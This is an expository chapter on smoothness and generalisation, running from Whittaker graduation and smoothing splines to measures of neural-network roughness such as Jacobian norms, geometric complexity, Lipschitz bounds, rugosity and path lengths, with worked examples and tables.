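# Smoothness, roughness penalties and generalisation in neural networks

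## Fitting noisy data with a smooth curve

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, that turns an input such as an image or a row of measurements into an output such as a label or a forecast. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs agree with a set of known examples. Generalisation means giving good outputs on new inputs as well. A large network can fit its examples with many different functions, and some of these predict new data far better than others. One old proposal is that smooth functions, whose output changes slowly and bends little as the input changes, predict best. Statisticians worked out this proposal for a single curve fitted to noisy points long before anyone trained a large network, and that case is still the easiest way to see what the proposal assumes.

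### Training error, test error and overfitting

Suppose an experimenter measures a quantity y at thirty values of x. Each measurement is the value of a true curve at that x plus a random error, so that yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + eᵢ, where g is unknown and the errors are independent with mean zero and variance σ². The training error of a candidate curve f is the average of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² over the thirty points. Its test error is the same average over fresh measurements from the same source. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. The experimenter can compute the training error exactly, but cares about the test error.

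Silverman (1985) pointed out in *Some Aspects of the Spline Smoothing Approach to Non-Parametric Regression Curve Fitting* that if nothing restricts f, any curve through all the points reduces the squared errors to zero, but a statistician would usually reject such a curve because its rapid fluctuations are implausible. Such a curve interpolates the data, meaning that it fits every training point exactly, including the noise. The true curve g does not interpolate, and its training error is about σ². A curve whose training error is far below σ² has therefore fitted some of the noise, which increases its error on new data. At any of the thirty inputs, an interpolating curve misses a fresh measurement by the difference between two independent errors, which has variance 2σ², whereas g misses it by a single error with variance σ². Overfitting means following the noise in the sample so closely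 that predictions become worse than those of a looser fit.

The harm from interpolation varies greatly. A network with more weights than training examples can memorise labels that are pure noise, but Litman and Guo (2026) note in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* that the same training procedure usually generalises on real data. Training error is zero in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

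### Why the data never fix the curve between the points

If a curve f fits the training points, adding a bump that is zero at every training input but nonzero at some other input x* leaves the training error unchanged. Depending on the bump's height, the new curve can predict any value at x*. A procedure that uses only training error therefore cannot distinguish the two curves.

Litman and Guo prove that the same holds for an entire training run. Fix a training set and an input z* outside it. Their Theorem E.7 asserts that two networks exist, both infinitely differentiable, that have identical outputs on the training examples at every moment of training and identical derivatives with respect to the weights there, yet whose predictions at z* change by different amounts. The proof takes a network F(w, z), with weights w and input z, and builds a second one:

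F̃(w, z) = F(w, z) + ψ(z) φ(w)

The function ψ is a bump over the inputs that is zero at every training example but not at z*. The function φ depends only on the weights, and its value differs between the start and end of training. Because ψ is zero at the training examples, the added term affects neither the outputs there nor the derivatives used in training, whatever the weights are. Both networks therefore follow the same path through weight space, with the same losses. Over training, the difference between their predictions at z* changes by ψ(z*) times the change in φ.

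The theorem shows that any guarantee about unseen inputs needs an assumption beyond the fit to the data. It is not evidence that ordinary networks hide bumps, since nobody would build F̃ on purpose. F and F̃ are both smooth in the sense of having derivatives of every order, so assuming that kind of smoothness does not exclude F̃. A useful assumption has to concern *how much* a function bends. A bump of height h and width d has a slope of about h/d and a second derivative of about h/d², so the integral of its squared second derivative is about h²/d³. Halving the width multiplies this integral by eight, which makes it very large for a bump narrow enough to fit between closely spaced data points.

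### From graduation to the smoothing spline

Actuaries faced this problem early. A table of death rates by age, computed from a limited number of deaths, has irregular jumps between ages that nobody believes are real. In *On a New Method of Graduation* (1923), Whittaker gave a worked example from an 1883 table of female annuitants, in which the raw figure is 1772 at age 54, falls to 1548 at age 55 and rises to 2022 at age 56. Actuaries used "graduation" to mean replacing such a series with a regular one that stays close to it. Scientists at the time mostly drew a freehand curve, which Whittaker thought too arbitrary for actuarial work.

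His method chooses the graduated series that minimises S + εF, where ε is a constant. The fidelity F is the sum of the squared gaps between the graduated and raw values. The smoothness S is the sum of the squared third differences of the graduated values (differences of differences of differences between neighbours). With ε = 0.01, the three figures above become 1734, 1815 and 1892, and the absolute gaps between graduated and raw values over the ten ages add up to 1438. With ε = 0.08, that total drops to 996 and the series is visibly rougher. Two established formulas gave totals of 1576 and 1595.

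*Divided Differences, Falling Factorials, and Discrete Splines* (2020) traces the idea to Bohlmann, who solved the same kind of problem with first differences in 1899 and whose work Whittaker seems not to have known. A penalty on first differences favours a short curve, one on second differences favours a curve with little bending, and one on third differences favours a curve whose bending changes little, as *Resolving features and derivatives in noisy data using weighted Whittaker-Henderson smoothing* (2025) explains. Actuaries in France, the United States and elsewhere still use Whittaker's method, according to *Whittaker--Henderson smoothing revisited* (2023).

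The step from a table to a continuous curve came through splines, which are curves assembled from polynomial pieces that join without a visible seam. Schoenberg (1946) studied them in *Contributions to the Problem of Approximation of Equidistant Data by Analytic Functions*, and in 1964, with Whittaker's method as his stated inspiration, he proposed the smoothing spline. In the form most statisticians use, the smoothing spline is the curve f that minimises

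Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

The sum measures misfit, and the integral is a roughness penalty. Because f″ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, the integral is zero for a straight line and grows as the curve bends more. The number λ sets the weight of roughness relative to misfit. As λ shrinks towards zero, misfit dominates and the solution approaches the least-bent curve that passes through every point. As λ grows without limit, the penalty rules out any bending and the solution approaches the ordinary least-squares straight line.

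Reinsch (1967), in *Smoothing by Spline Functions*, gave a fast algorithm for smoothing splines and tested it by estimating derivatives from a table of sin x in steps of one degree, rounded to four decimal places. The only noise was the rounding error, at most 0.00005 per entry. A spline through every entry gave second derivatives with a typical error of 0.67, although the true second derivative never exceeds 1 in size. A smoothing spline reduced the error to 0.0042. The two curves had almost the same values, but fitting every entry exactly turned tiny rounding errors into large errors in the second derivative.

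### Why the answer is a cubic spline

Nothing in the objective mentions cubic polynomials, yet the minimiser always consists of them. The argument runs in two steps. Suppose first that someone has settled the heights of the curve at the data points. The misfit then has a definite value, and the only task left is to join those heights with as little bending as possible. Let g be the natural cubic spline through them: a cubic on each interval, with slope and second derivative continuous at the joins (the "knots"), and with no second derivative at the two ends. Let f be any other twice-differentiable curve through the same heights, and write h = f − g, which is zero at every data point. Then

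∫ f″² = ∫ g″² + 2 ∫ g″h″ + ∫ h″²

Integration by parts turns the middle integral into −∫ g‴h′, because g″ vanishes at both ends. On each interval g‴ is constant, and the integral of h′ is the change in h, which is zero. So the middle term disappears, and f is rougher than g unless h″ is zero everywhere. In that case h is a straight line that equals zero at two or more points, so it is zero everywhere. For every curve other than a natural cubic spline, there is therefore a natural cubic spline with the same misfit and less roughness, so only natural cubic splines can be solutions. *One-step smoothing splines instrumental regression* (2023) uses the same comparison and stresses that this form is not imposed on the solution. Reinsch derived the result with the calculus of variations, and Cline, in *An Expansion of the Derivation of the Spline Smoothing Theory*, reworked his derivation using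 ordinary calculus and linear algebra.

The result reduces a search over all curves to a search over the curve's heights at the n inputs. Both terms of the objective are quadratic in those heights, so the best heights solve a set of linear equations. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020), which compares wide neural networks with splines, gives the fitted values as (I + λA)⁻¹Y, where Y is the vector of observations, I is the identity matrix, and A depends only on the positions of the inputs. Silverman reported that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of points.

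### What the penalty does to each frequency

The penalty favours low frequencies. For the sine wave sin(wx), the second derivative is −w² sin(wx), and its square is w⁴ sin²(wx). Over a long interval, sin²(wx) averages one half whatever w is, so the roughness of a wave of fixed height grows as the fourth power of its frequency w. Doubling the frequency multiplies the roughness by 16.

For evenly spaced data, the smoothing spline treats each frequency separately. Suppose the data contain a wave of frequency w and height c, and the fit contains the same wave with height a. Measure both terms of the objective as averages along the curve, which only changes the units of λ. The wave then contributes (c − a)² + λw⁴a², up to a common factor of one half, and the best choice is a = c / (1 + λw⁴). With λ = 0.01 the multipliers are:

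| Frequency w | Roughness relative to w = 1 | Share of the wave that the fit keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 81 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 625 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The spline leaves slow waves almost unchanged, halves the amplitude of waves at frequency w = λ^(−1/4), about 3.2 here, and removes fast ones. Craven and Wahba (1979) derived this in *Smoothing Noisy Data with Spline Functions* for periodic, evenly spaced data. They identified the multiplier as a Butterworth filter, a standard low-pass filter in electrical engineering. The simple formula holds for frequencies well below the number of data points.

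Independent errors spread their energy evenly over all frequencies. If the true curve has most of its energy at low frequencies, the filter removes much noise and little signal. If the true curve oscillates at w = 10, the same filter removes 99% of the oscillation and produces a nearly flat line. The mathematics of the spline is the same in both cases, so whether smoothing helps depends on the true curve.

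Silverman described the same behaviour without using frequencies. Away from the ends of the data, the spline is close to a moving average in which each observation's influence on the curve decays exponentially with distance. The width of the averaging window grows as the fourth root of λ, so doubling the width requires multiplying λ by 16. The window is also narrower where the data are denser.

### Choosing λ

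Training error is useless for choosing λ, because it is always smallest at λ = 0. Whittaker tried two or three values of his constant and kept the one that gave the most satisfactory result. Silverman thought choosing by eye was adequate for many purposes, and saw a risk that a fully automatic method would encourage blind use.

The usual automatic method is cross-validation. One leaves out a single data point, fits the spline to the rest, and records how badly the curve predicts the missing point. Doing this for every point in turn and averaging the squared misses gives an estimate of test error for that λ, and one chooses the λ with the lowest estimate. It sounds like n separate fits for every candidate λ, but Craven and Wahba showed that a single fit is enough. Let z be the prediction at xₖ from the spline that never saw point k. If one puts the point back with the made-up value z, the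 refitted curve does not change, since the new point agrees with it perfectly. Fitted values depend linearly on the data, so raising the value at xₖ from z to the real yₖ moves the fit there by aₖₖ(yₖ − z). The coefficient aₖₖ measures how strongly the fit at point k responds to its own observation. Rearranging gives

yₖ − z = (yₖ − f(xₖ)) / (1 − aₖₖ)

so the honest prediction error is the ordinary training residual, enlarged according to how far the curve has chased that point. Generalised cross-validation replaces each aₖₖ by the average of them all. In simulations with 50 data points and several smooth curves and noise levels, Craven and Wahba found that it typically led to an error between 1.01 and 1.4 times the smallest that any λ could have achieved.

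An earlier rule, from Reinsch, picks λ so that the mean squared residual equals the known noise variance. In a comparison with cross-validation, this rule consistently smoothed too much, because even the best fit absorbs a little noise and its residuals should therefore be slightly smaller than the noise itself. Cross-validation, however, needs errors that are independent of one another. When neighbouring errors rise and fall together, the neighbours of a missing point help to predict its error as well as its true value, and the method picks a λ that is too small.

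### The penalty as a prior belief

Whittaker treated smoothing as a problem in probability. He argued that the raw figures would be the most probable values if there were no prior reason to believe that the true values form a smooth series. He gave each candidate series a prior probability that falls as its roughness rises, multiplied it by the probability of the observations given that series, and looked for the series with the largest product.

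The spline can be interpreted in the same way. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and suppose that before seeing any data one gives a curve f a probability proportional to exp(−(μ/2) ∫ f″²), where a larger μ expresses a firmer belief that the curve bends little. By Bayes' rule, the most probable curve after seeing the data minimises Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/σ² + μ ∫ f″². Multiplying by σ² gives the smoothing spline with λ = σ²μ, so noisier data or a firmer belief means a larger λ. All straight lines have zero roughness, so this prior treats them as equally plausible, however steep they are. Silverman pointed out that if the prior ranges over all possible curves, the resulting distribution gives zero probability to curves with a finite penalty, even though the method is meant to choose among them. He avoided this paradox by restricting the prior to cubic splines with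 knots at the data points.

Treating the assumptions as beliefs makes it possible to check them. Silverman fitted a spline to accelerometer readings from a simulated motorcycle crash used to test helmets. The readings are steady at first and then scatter widely. The automatic spline caught the overall shape but did not follow the first bend closely enough. A plot of the residuals showed that the method had assumed the same noise everywhere, although the early readings were much more precise than the later ones. When he weighted each observation by its estimated precision, the curve followed the early readings more closely.

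### From curves to networks

The slope of a curve is the change in output per unit change in input. A network usually has many inputs and several outputs, so it has one slope for each input-output pair. The Jacobian is the matrix of these slopes. For a network that maps a 1,000-pixel image to ten class scores, it has ten rows and 1,000 columns, and its entries change from one image to the next. Splines also extend to several inputs, though smoothness gives less assurance as the number of inputs grows.

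Many networks are ReLU networks. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, z, and outputs max(0, z). With one input, such a network computes a function made of straight segments joined at kinks. The spline penalty cannot show which of these functions are rougher, because it is infinite for any function with a kink, however slight. The second derivative is zero on each segment, but if a kink where the slope changes by s is rounded over a width d, its roughness is about s²/d, which grows without limit as d shrinks.

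Weight decay, the penalty engineers most often add when training a network, is a constant times the sum of the squared weights. It has the same place in the objective as λ ∫ f″², but it acts on the weights, so it affects the shape of the function only indirectly.

People often confuse two kinds of curvature. Input curvature, which the spline penalty measures, is how fast the slope of the learned function changes as the *input* changes. Loss curvature is how fast the slope of the training loss changes as the *weights* change. A flat minimum is a setting of the weights with low loss curvature, so small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

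A network with two weights shows that functions with the same input curvature can have different loss curvature. Let f(x) = a · max(0, bx), and train it on the single example x = 1, y = 1 with squared error, so that the loss is (ab − 1)² when b is positive. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both have zero loss and compute the same function, max(0, x), so their input curvature is identical. The loss curvature in the steepest direction is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for the first setting and about 200 for the second. Weight decay also penalises the second setting more, since its squared weights add up to about 100, compared with 2 for the first.

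Litman and Guo's construction gives the opposite case. F and F̃ have the same outputs on the training examples for every setting of the weights, so their training losses have the same curvature in the weights everywhere. But the bump can make F̃ curve arbitrarily sharply as a function of its input.

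## How the smoothness of a network is measured

The integral of f″² is a workable measure of roughness for a single curve, but it does not carry over to networks. A network may have thousands of inputs, the kinks of a ReLU network make the integral infinite, and real images or measurements occupy only a small part of the input space. Researchers have therefore proposed many other measures. Some measure how steep the function is and others how much it bends, and they can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

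### Slope at the data points

The most direct approach is to compute the Jacobian J at a data point and reduce it to one number, usually the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) explained this norm using random noise. If independent noise of small variance ε is added to every input coordinate, the output changes by about J times the noise, and the expected squared length of that change is about ε‖J‖². The Frobenius norm therefore measures how strongly the network responds to a typical small disturbance.

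A classifier computes one score per class and then turns the scores into probabilities with a fixed formula, the softmax. Novak and colleagues differentiated the probabilities and averaged the Frobenius norm over test images. Geometric complexity, which Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, uses the scores instead, squares the norm, and averages over the training set D:

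GC = (1/|D|) Σ ‖J(x)‖²

The geometric complexity of a linear function f(x) = Ax + b is ‖A‖², whatever the data. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with a different matrix Aᵢ on each piece, so its geometric complexity is the average of ‖Aᵢ‖² weighted by the share of the data that falls on each piece. A random batch of examples that falls on the pieces in similar proportions gives nearly the same value, so the measure takes little enough computation to track during training.

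Evaluating the Jacobian at every training example can take a lot of computation. One backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian, and a classifier for ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, has a Jacobian of 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) estimated that evaluating it at all the training images takes almost as much computation as training the network once, and used subsets instead.

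### The steepest slope anywhere

The Lipschitz constant of a network f is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, or equivalently the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ holds for every x and y. It equals the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches at any input, where the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The Lipschitz constant therefore measures the worst case over inputs and directions of disturbance, whereas geometric complexity (GC) averages over both. Dherin and colleagues relate the two by the inequality GC ≤ min(k, d) L² for a network with d inputs and k outputs. A small L therefore guarantees a low geometric complexity, but a network with low geometric complexity can still have a large L, because it can change slowly at the training points and steeply elsewhere.

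The largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over many data points is an easily computed lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L. The commonly used upper bound is the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices. It holds because a ReLU never increases a distance, and if one layer stretches distances by at most s₁ and the next by at most s₂, the two together stretch them by at most s₁s₂.

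The spectral norm of a single matrix W takes little computation to estimate. One starts with a random vector and multiplies it alternately by W and its transpose, rescaling it to length one each time. Each round enlarges the vector's component in the direction W stretches most, relative to the rest, until the vector points almost entirely that way. The factor by which W stretches it is then close to the spectral norm. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, note that the error after T rounds shrinks like (σ₂/σ₁)ᵀ, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest and second-largest stretching factors. The method is therefore slow only when σ₁ and σ₂ are nearly equal.

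The gap between the bounds is small in small networks and enormous in large ones. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer on a synthetic function of two inputs. With only two inputs, a grid search over the plane comes close to the true Lipschitz constant. The table also gives SeqLip, their refinement of the product.

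| Layers | Grid search | SeqLip | Product of spectral norms | Product ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.56 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 5 |
| 5 | 7.10 | 72.9 | 134 | 19 |
| 7 | 6.51 | 130 | 295 | 45 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 | 1,126 |

The true constant hardly depends on depth here, while the product grows by a factor of almost 600. For ResNet50, a fifty-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found that the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the lower bound. Overestimating by a factor of 6.3 at each layer would produce a gap that large, since 6.3⁵⁰ is about 10⁴⁰.

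They argue that the lower bound is much closer than the product to the slopes that matter in practice. In a toy problem with two inputs and three classes, the steepest slope at a training point was 135.8, the steepest among a million points spread over the whole square was 144.2, and the product was 389.1. For a smaller ImageNet network, ResNet18, they blended the 1,000 steepest training images with one another and measured the slope at a million blends. The slopes rose by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence about inputs near the data, but it doesn't show how steep the network is at inputs that look nothing like a photograph.

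Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, may have no finite Lipschitz constant. Their central operation, self-attention, combines the parts of an input using weights that depend on the input, and Luo and colleagues point out that its slope grows with the size of the input. One can still bound the slope within a limited region of inputs.

### The product of norms for |x|

A two-layer network can compute the absolute value exactly:

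|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The slope is −1 or 1 everywhere, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer has weights (1, −1) and the second has weights (1, 1). The spectral norm of a single row or column is its length, which is √2 for both layers, so the product of the two norms is 2.

The slope could reach 2 only if the first layer sent its output in the direction that the second layer stretches most. The first layer sends every input along (1, −1), but the second layer stretches most along (1, 1), which is at right angles. The ReLUs in between can only switch units on and off. With one unit on, half of the combined stretching remains, and the slope is √2 × ½ × √2 = 1.

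Scaman and Virmaux identified this misalignment as a general reason why the product is loose. SeqLip multiplies the product by the best alignment that any pattern of switching could achieve between each pair of neighbouring layers, and for |x| it gives exactly 1. For two random directions in a wide layer, the best achievable alignment approaches 1/π. Under idealised conditions, SeqLip is therefore smaller than the product by a factor of π for each layer of ReLUs, or about 97 in total for a network with five weight matrices. The reduction is smaller for trained networks. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, SeqLip lowered the bound from 36 million to 5.5 million, and Scaman and Virmaux could not tell how far that was from the true value.

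If a two-layer ReLU network computes |x|, the product of its spectral norms is at least 2 whatever its weights, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. The network is a sum of units aᵢ ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ) plus a constant. The two spectral norms are the lengths of the vectors a and w, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their product is at least Σ|aᵢwᵢ|. Each unit changes the slope of the function by at most |aᵢwᵢ|, at its kink, so the sum is at least the total change in slope, which is 2 for |x|. With one input and one output, the product therefore limits the total change in slope as well as the maximum slope. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) used |x| to make this point about a related bound built from weight norms. It attributed the gap to the variation in slope and noted that a penalty on the bound competes directly with learning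 the function.

The product also depends on which weights represent the function. Multiplying a unit's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α. Doing this to one unit of the |x| network raises the product from 2 to 10.1. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product. They also give a two-unit chain, y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y), with a product of one million. Its true Lipschitz constant is 0, because y is never negative and so z is always zero.

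### Why the exact constant is out of reach

In a two-layer ReLU network with weight matrices M₁ and M₂, the Jacobian is M₂DM₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a one for each active hidden unit and a zero for each inactive one. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of M₂DM₁ over all the patterns D that occur. With 100 hidden units there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰.

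Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. A fast general method would therefore yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, so none exists unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that for three-layer ReLU networks, even approximating the constant within *any* factor is NP-hard. If the output of a two-layer network without biases (the constants added inside the units) is passed through one more ReLU, the result is zero everywhere, with Lipschitz constant 0, exactly when the original output is never positive. An estimate that is correct within some factor, however large, must be 0 in that case and positive otherwise. It would therefore determine whether the original output is ever positive, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

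The local Lipschitz constant can be computed exactly for small networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) describes LipMIP, which represents the on-off states as zero-one variables and solves the maximisation with a standard integer-programming solver. It works over a bounded region, for networks with a single output, and measures size by sums or maxima of absolute values instead of Euclidean length.

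### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

An intermediate method uses the fact that if the input to a ReLU changes by u, its output changes by some p between 0 and u, so p(u − p) ≥ 0. The product of spectral norms uses only the weaker fact that |p| ≤ |u|.

For |x| the extra fact is enough to recover the true constant. Let the input change by Δ, and let p and q be the changes in the outputs of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Then p(Δ − p) ≥ 0 and q(−Δ − q) ≥ 0. Expanding the brackets confirms the identity

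Δ² − (p + q)² = (Δ − p + q)² + 2p(Δ − p) + 2q(−Δ − q)

No term on the right can be negative, so the output change p + q is never larger in size than Δ, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presents LipSDP, a method that automates the search for such a proof. LipSDP assigns each unit a non-negative multiplier (both multipliers equal 2 in the identity above) and searches for the smallest L² for which the remaining expression is never negative. This is a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably at moderate size.

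The calculation uses the multipliers and weights but not the biases, so the answer has to hold for every choice of biases. For example, ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) equals x for positive x and zero for negative x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of spectral norms gives √13 × √2, about 5.1, and LipSDP gives 3. The value 3 is correct for ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 2), which has the same weights but a different bias, because its slope is 3 between x = 0 and x = 1. Kuang and colleagues show that changing only the biases can move the true constant of a two-layer network from 0 up to a value proportional to its width, without changing the bound.

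They also timed the alternatives on a three-layer network with 100 units per layer, trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The plain product gave a bound of 26.78. ECLipsE, a faster relative of LipSDP that handles one layer at a time, gave 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Searching for the rescaling of the units that makes the product smallest gave 21.94 in 31 seconds. This rescaling changes the weights but not the function the network computes, and it achieved a little over half of ECLipsE's improvement on the plain product.

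*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) explains that LipSDP becomes computationally demanding for deep networks because the matrix in its constraint grows with every layer. It describes ECLipsE's bounds as nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and says a third method, EP-LipSDP, reaches the same optimum by solving an eigenvalue problem. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) sets the slope limits separately for each unit, which suits bounds over a small region. A unit that stays off throughout the region has slope 0 there, and one that stays on has slope 1, so a single value replaces the allowed range of 0 to 1.

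### Where a ReLU network bends

The size of a function's slope gives little information about how much the function bends. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the line f(x) = x has slope 1 everywhere, while a sawtooth alternately rises with slope 1 and falls with slope −1. The size of the slope is 1 at almost every point of both, so their Jacobian norms, geometric complexities and Lipschitz constants are equal, however many teeth the sawtooth has.

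The standard measure of bending is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. For one output and the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet classifier, it has about 23 billion entries. It is also useless for a ReLU network, which bends only at its kinks, because the Hessian is undefined there and zero everywhere else.

Smoothness can be measured by counting the kinks along a path through input space. Novak and colleagues gave every hidden unit a code, 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off, so the full list of codes identifies the linear piece an input lies in. They then moved a test image sideways until it came back to where it started and counted how many codes changed on the way. A barely visible kink counts as much as a sharp one, and some code changes produce no kink at all. For example, the function x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two code changes at zero but no bend there. Novak and colleagues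 point out that summing the changes in the Jacobian would measure curvature properly, but they counted code changes partly because the full sum takes too much computation on a finely sampled path.

Rugosity, from LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation*, does use the size of the change. It starts from the assumption that the data lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. For a smooth network, rugosity is

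C = (∫ ‖H(x)‖ᵖ dx)^(1/p)

where the integral runs over the surface and H is the tangent Hessian, which contains only the second derivatives along directions within the surface. C is zero exactly when the function is linear along the data, even if it bends sharply in directions that the data never take. For a ReLU network, LeJeune and colleagues replace H by a finite difference: they compare the Jacobian at x with the Jacobian a small step ε away, in a random direction along the surface, and divide by ε. Averaging over a few directions and all the data points gives an estimate. The result depends on ε, since a step that is too short crosses no kink at all.

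Rugosity can change a lot while the slope, measured by the Jacobian norm, barely changes. For a residual network (one whose layers add corrections to their inputs) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images lowered the rugosity at the training images from 0.43 to 0.10. The Jacobian norm rose only from 105.0 to 107.3.

### Measuring along lines between data points

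Volhejn and Lampert, in *Does SGD Implicitly Optimize for Smoothness?*, defined four measures for networks with one output, two of slope and two of bending:

- The gradient norm is the average length of the gradient at data points.
- The function path length takes two random data points, walks in a straight line from one to the other, and adds up every rise and fall of the output. It then averages over pairs.
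- The gradient path length does the same with the gradient in place of the output. For a ReLU network it adds up the jumps in the gradient at the kinks along the way.
- The weights product, Σ|aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖, multiplies the size of each unit's input weights by the size of its output weight and sums over the units. It applies only to two-layer ReLU networks, and others know it as the path norm.

They estimated the gradient norm from 1,000 held-out examples and the path lengths from 1,000 pairs, with 100 points on the line between each pair. The gradient path length therefore takes 100,000 gradient evaluations, which is modest compared with computing a full Hessian. This method can miss a bump narrower than the spacing between points, because the gradient returns to its old value before the next point.

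To justify the measures of bending, Volhejn and Lampert compare the line f(x) = x with a function that is zero up to x = ½ and then rises with slope 2. Both have an average slope of 1 and a function path length of ⅓, but the gradient path length is zero for the line and positive for the bent function. Geometric complexity also distinguishes them, because it squares the slope before averaging, which gives 1 for the line and 2 for the bent function, but it cannot distinguish the line from the sawtooth.

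The weights product can be computed without sampling. Each term |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ is the size of the jump in the gradient at that unit's kink, so for a network with one input, the sum equals the total absolute change in slope if no two kinks coincide. Kinks that coincide may cancel. For example, x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a weights product of 2 but is a straight line. The measure also counts kinks in regions that contain no data.

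### The curvature rate

Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, proposed going beyond the second derivative. The curvature rate is the exponential rate at which the derivatives grow as one keeps differentiating:

λ = lim sup (1/n) log ‖Dⁿf‖

For the wave sin(wx), each differentiation multiplies the height by w, so λ = log w. A function with no frequencies above Ω has a λ of at most log Ω. In this respect the measure resembles the spline penalty, which grows as the fourth power of frequency. Poschl also equates λ with −log R, where R is the radius of convergence of the function's power series, but this does not hold in general. One of the paper's own examples, 1/(1 − x), has R = 1, so −log R = 0. Its nth derivative at zero is n!, which grows faster than any exponential, so its λ is infinite.

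For networks, Poschl fits a straight line to log ‖Dⁿf‖ for the first few n and takes its slope. The slope depends on how many derivatives the fit includes. On Two Moons, a toy problem of two interleaved crescents, stopping at the third, fourth or fifth derivative gave 1.39, 1.63 and 1.82. The method also assumes that the function's higher derivatives are informative. In a ReLU network, the second and higher derivatives are zero on each linear piece and don't reflect the kinks between pieces. Poschl's Two Moons networks used tanh, a smooth activation function, and most of the measurements differentiate the loss instead of the scores.

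### Doubling every score

Doubling every score of a classifier changes none of its predictions, because the largest score is still the largest. But it also doubles the Jacobian of the scores, the Lipschitz constant and both of its bounds, the path lengths, the weights product and the rugosity, and it quadruples the geometric complexity. The classifier is therefore rougher by any of these measures.

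Measures that differentiate the probabilities also depend on the scale of the scores. With two classes whose scores differ by s, the probability of the leading class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its slope with respect to s is p(1 − p). At an image where s = 4, that slope is 0.0177. Doubling the scores makes the difference 8, and the slope with respect to the original s drops to 0.00067. On the boundary between the classes, where s = 0, the slope rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Doubling the scores therefore lowers the Jacobian norm of Novak and colleagues by a factor of 26 at images where s = 4, and quadruples the geometric complexity.

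This sensitivity to scale matters in practice because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as correct scores grow, so longer training tends to produce larger scores. For a network with 256 units per hidden layer, Khromov and Singh recorded a lower bound 63 times higher at the end of training than at the start. They suggested the loss as one reason, but found similar growth with squared error, where the targets fix the scale of the outputs. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the number of linear pieces. It doesn't change the curvature rate of the scores either, because doubling f adds the same amount to every log ‖Dⁿf‖ and so leaves the slope of the line unchanged. The standard correction for the other measures is to divide by the margin, which is the score for the right class minus the highest score for a wrong one.

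Input units create a similar difficulty. If one network takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and another takes the same pixels scaled from 0 to 255, their slopes differ by a factor of 255 for the same predictions. This change of units does affect the curvature rate, shifting it by log 255, about 5.5. Poschl reports values near 2 for good networks on Two Moons and near −3 on MNIST, and interprets the difference as a property of the tasks, but a change of units alone could produce a gap of that size.

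### On the data and away from it

Suppose half the data lie at x = 0 with target 0 and half at x = 1 with target 1. One network fits them with the line f(x) = x. Another stays at 0 until x = 0.495, climbs to 1 by x = 0.505, and stays there.

| Measure | Line | Sudden step |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric complexity | 1 | 0 |
| Lipschitz constant | 1 | 100 |
| Function path length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient path length | 0 | 100 |

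The step is the smoother function by geometric complexity, because it is flat at every data point, but a hundred times rougher by the Lipschitz constant. The path lengths also depend on how the function behaves between data points, but only along the straight lines joining them. If Litman and Guo's hidden bump, from the previous section, were away from those lines, only the Lipschitz constant, of these measures, would detect it.

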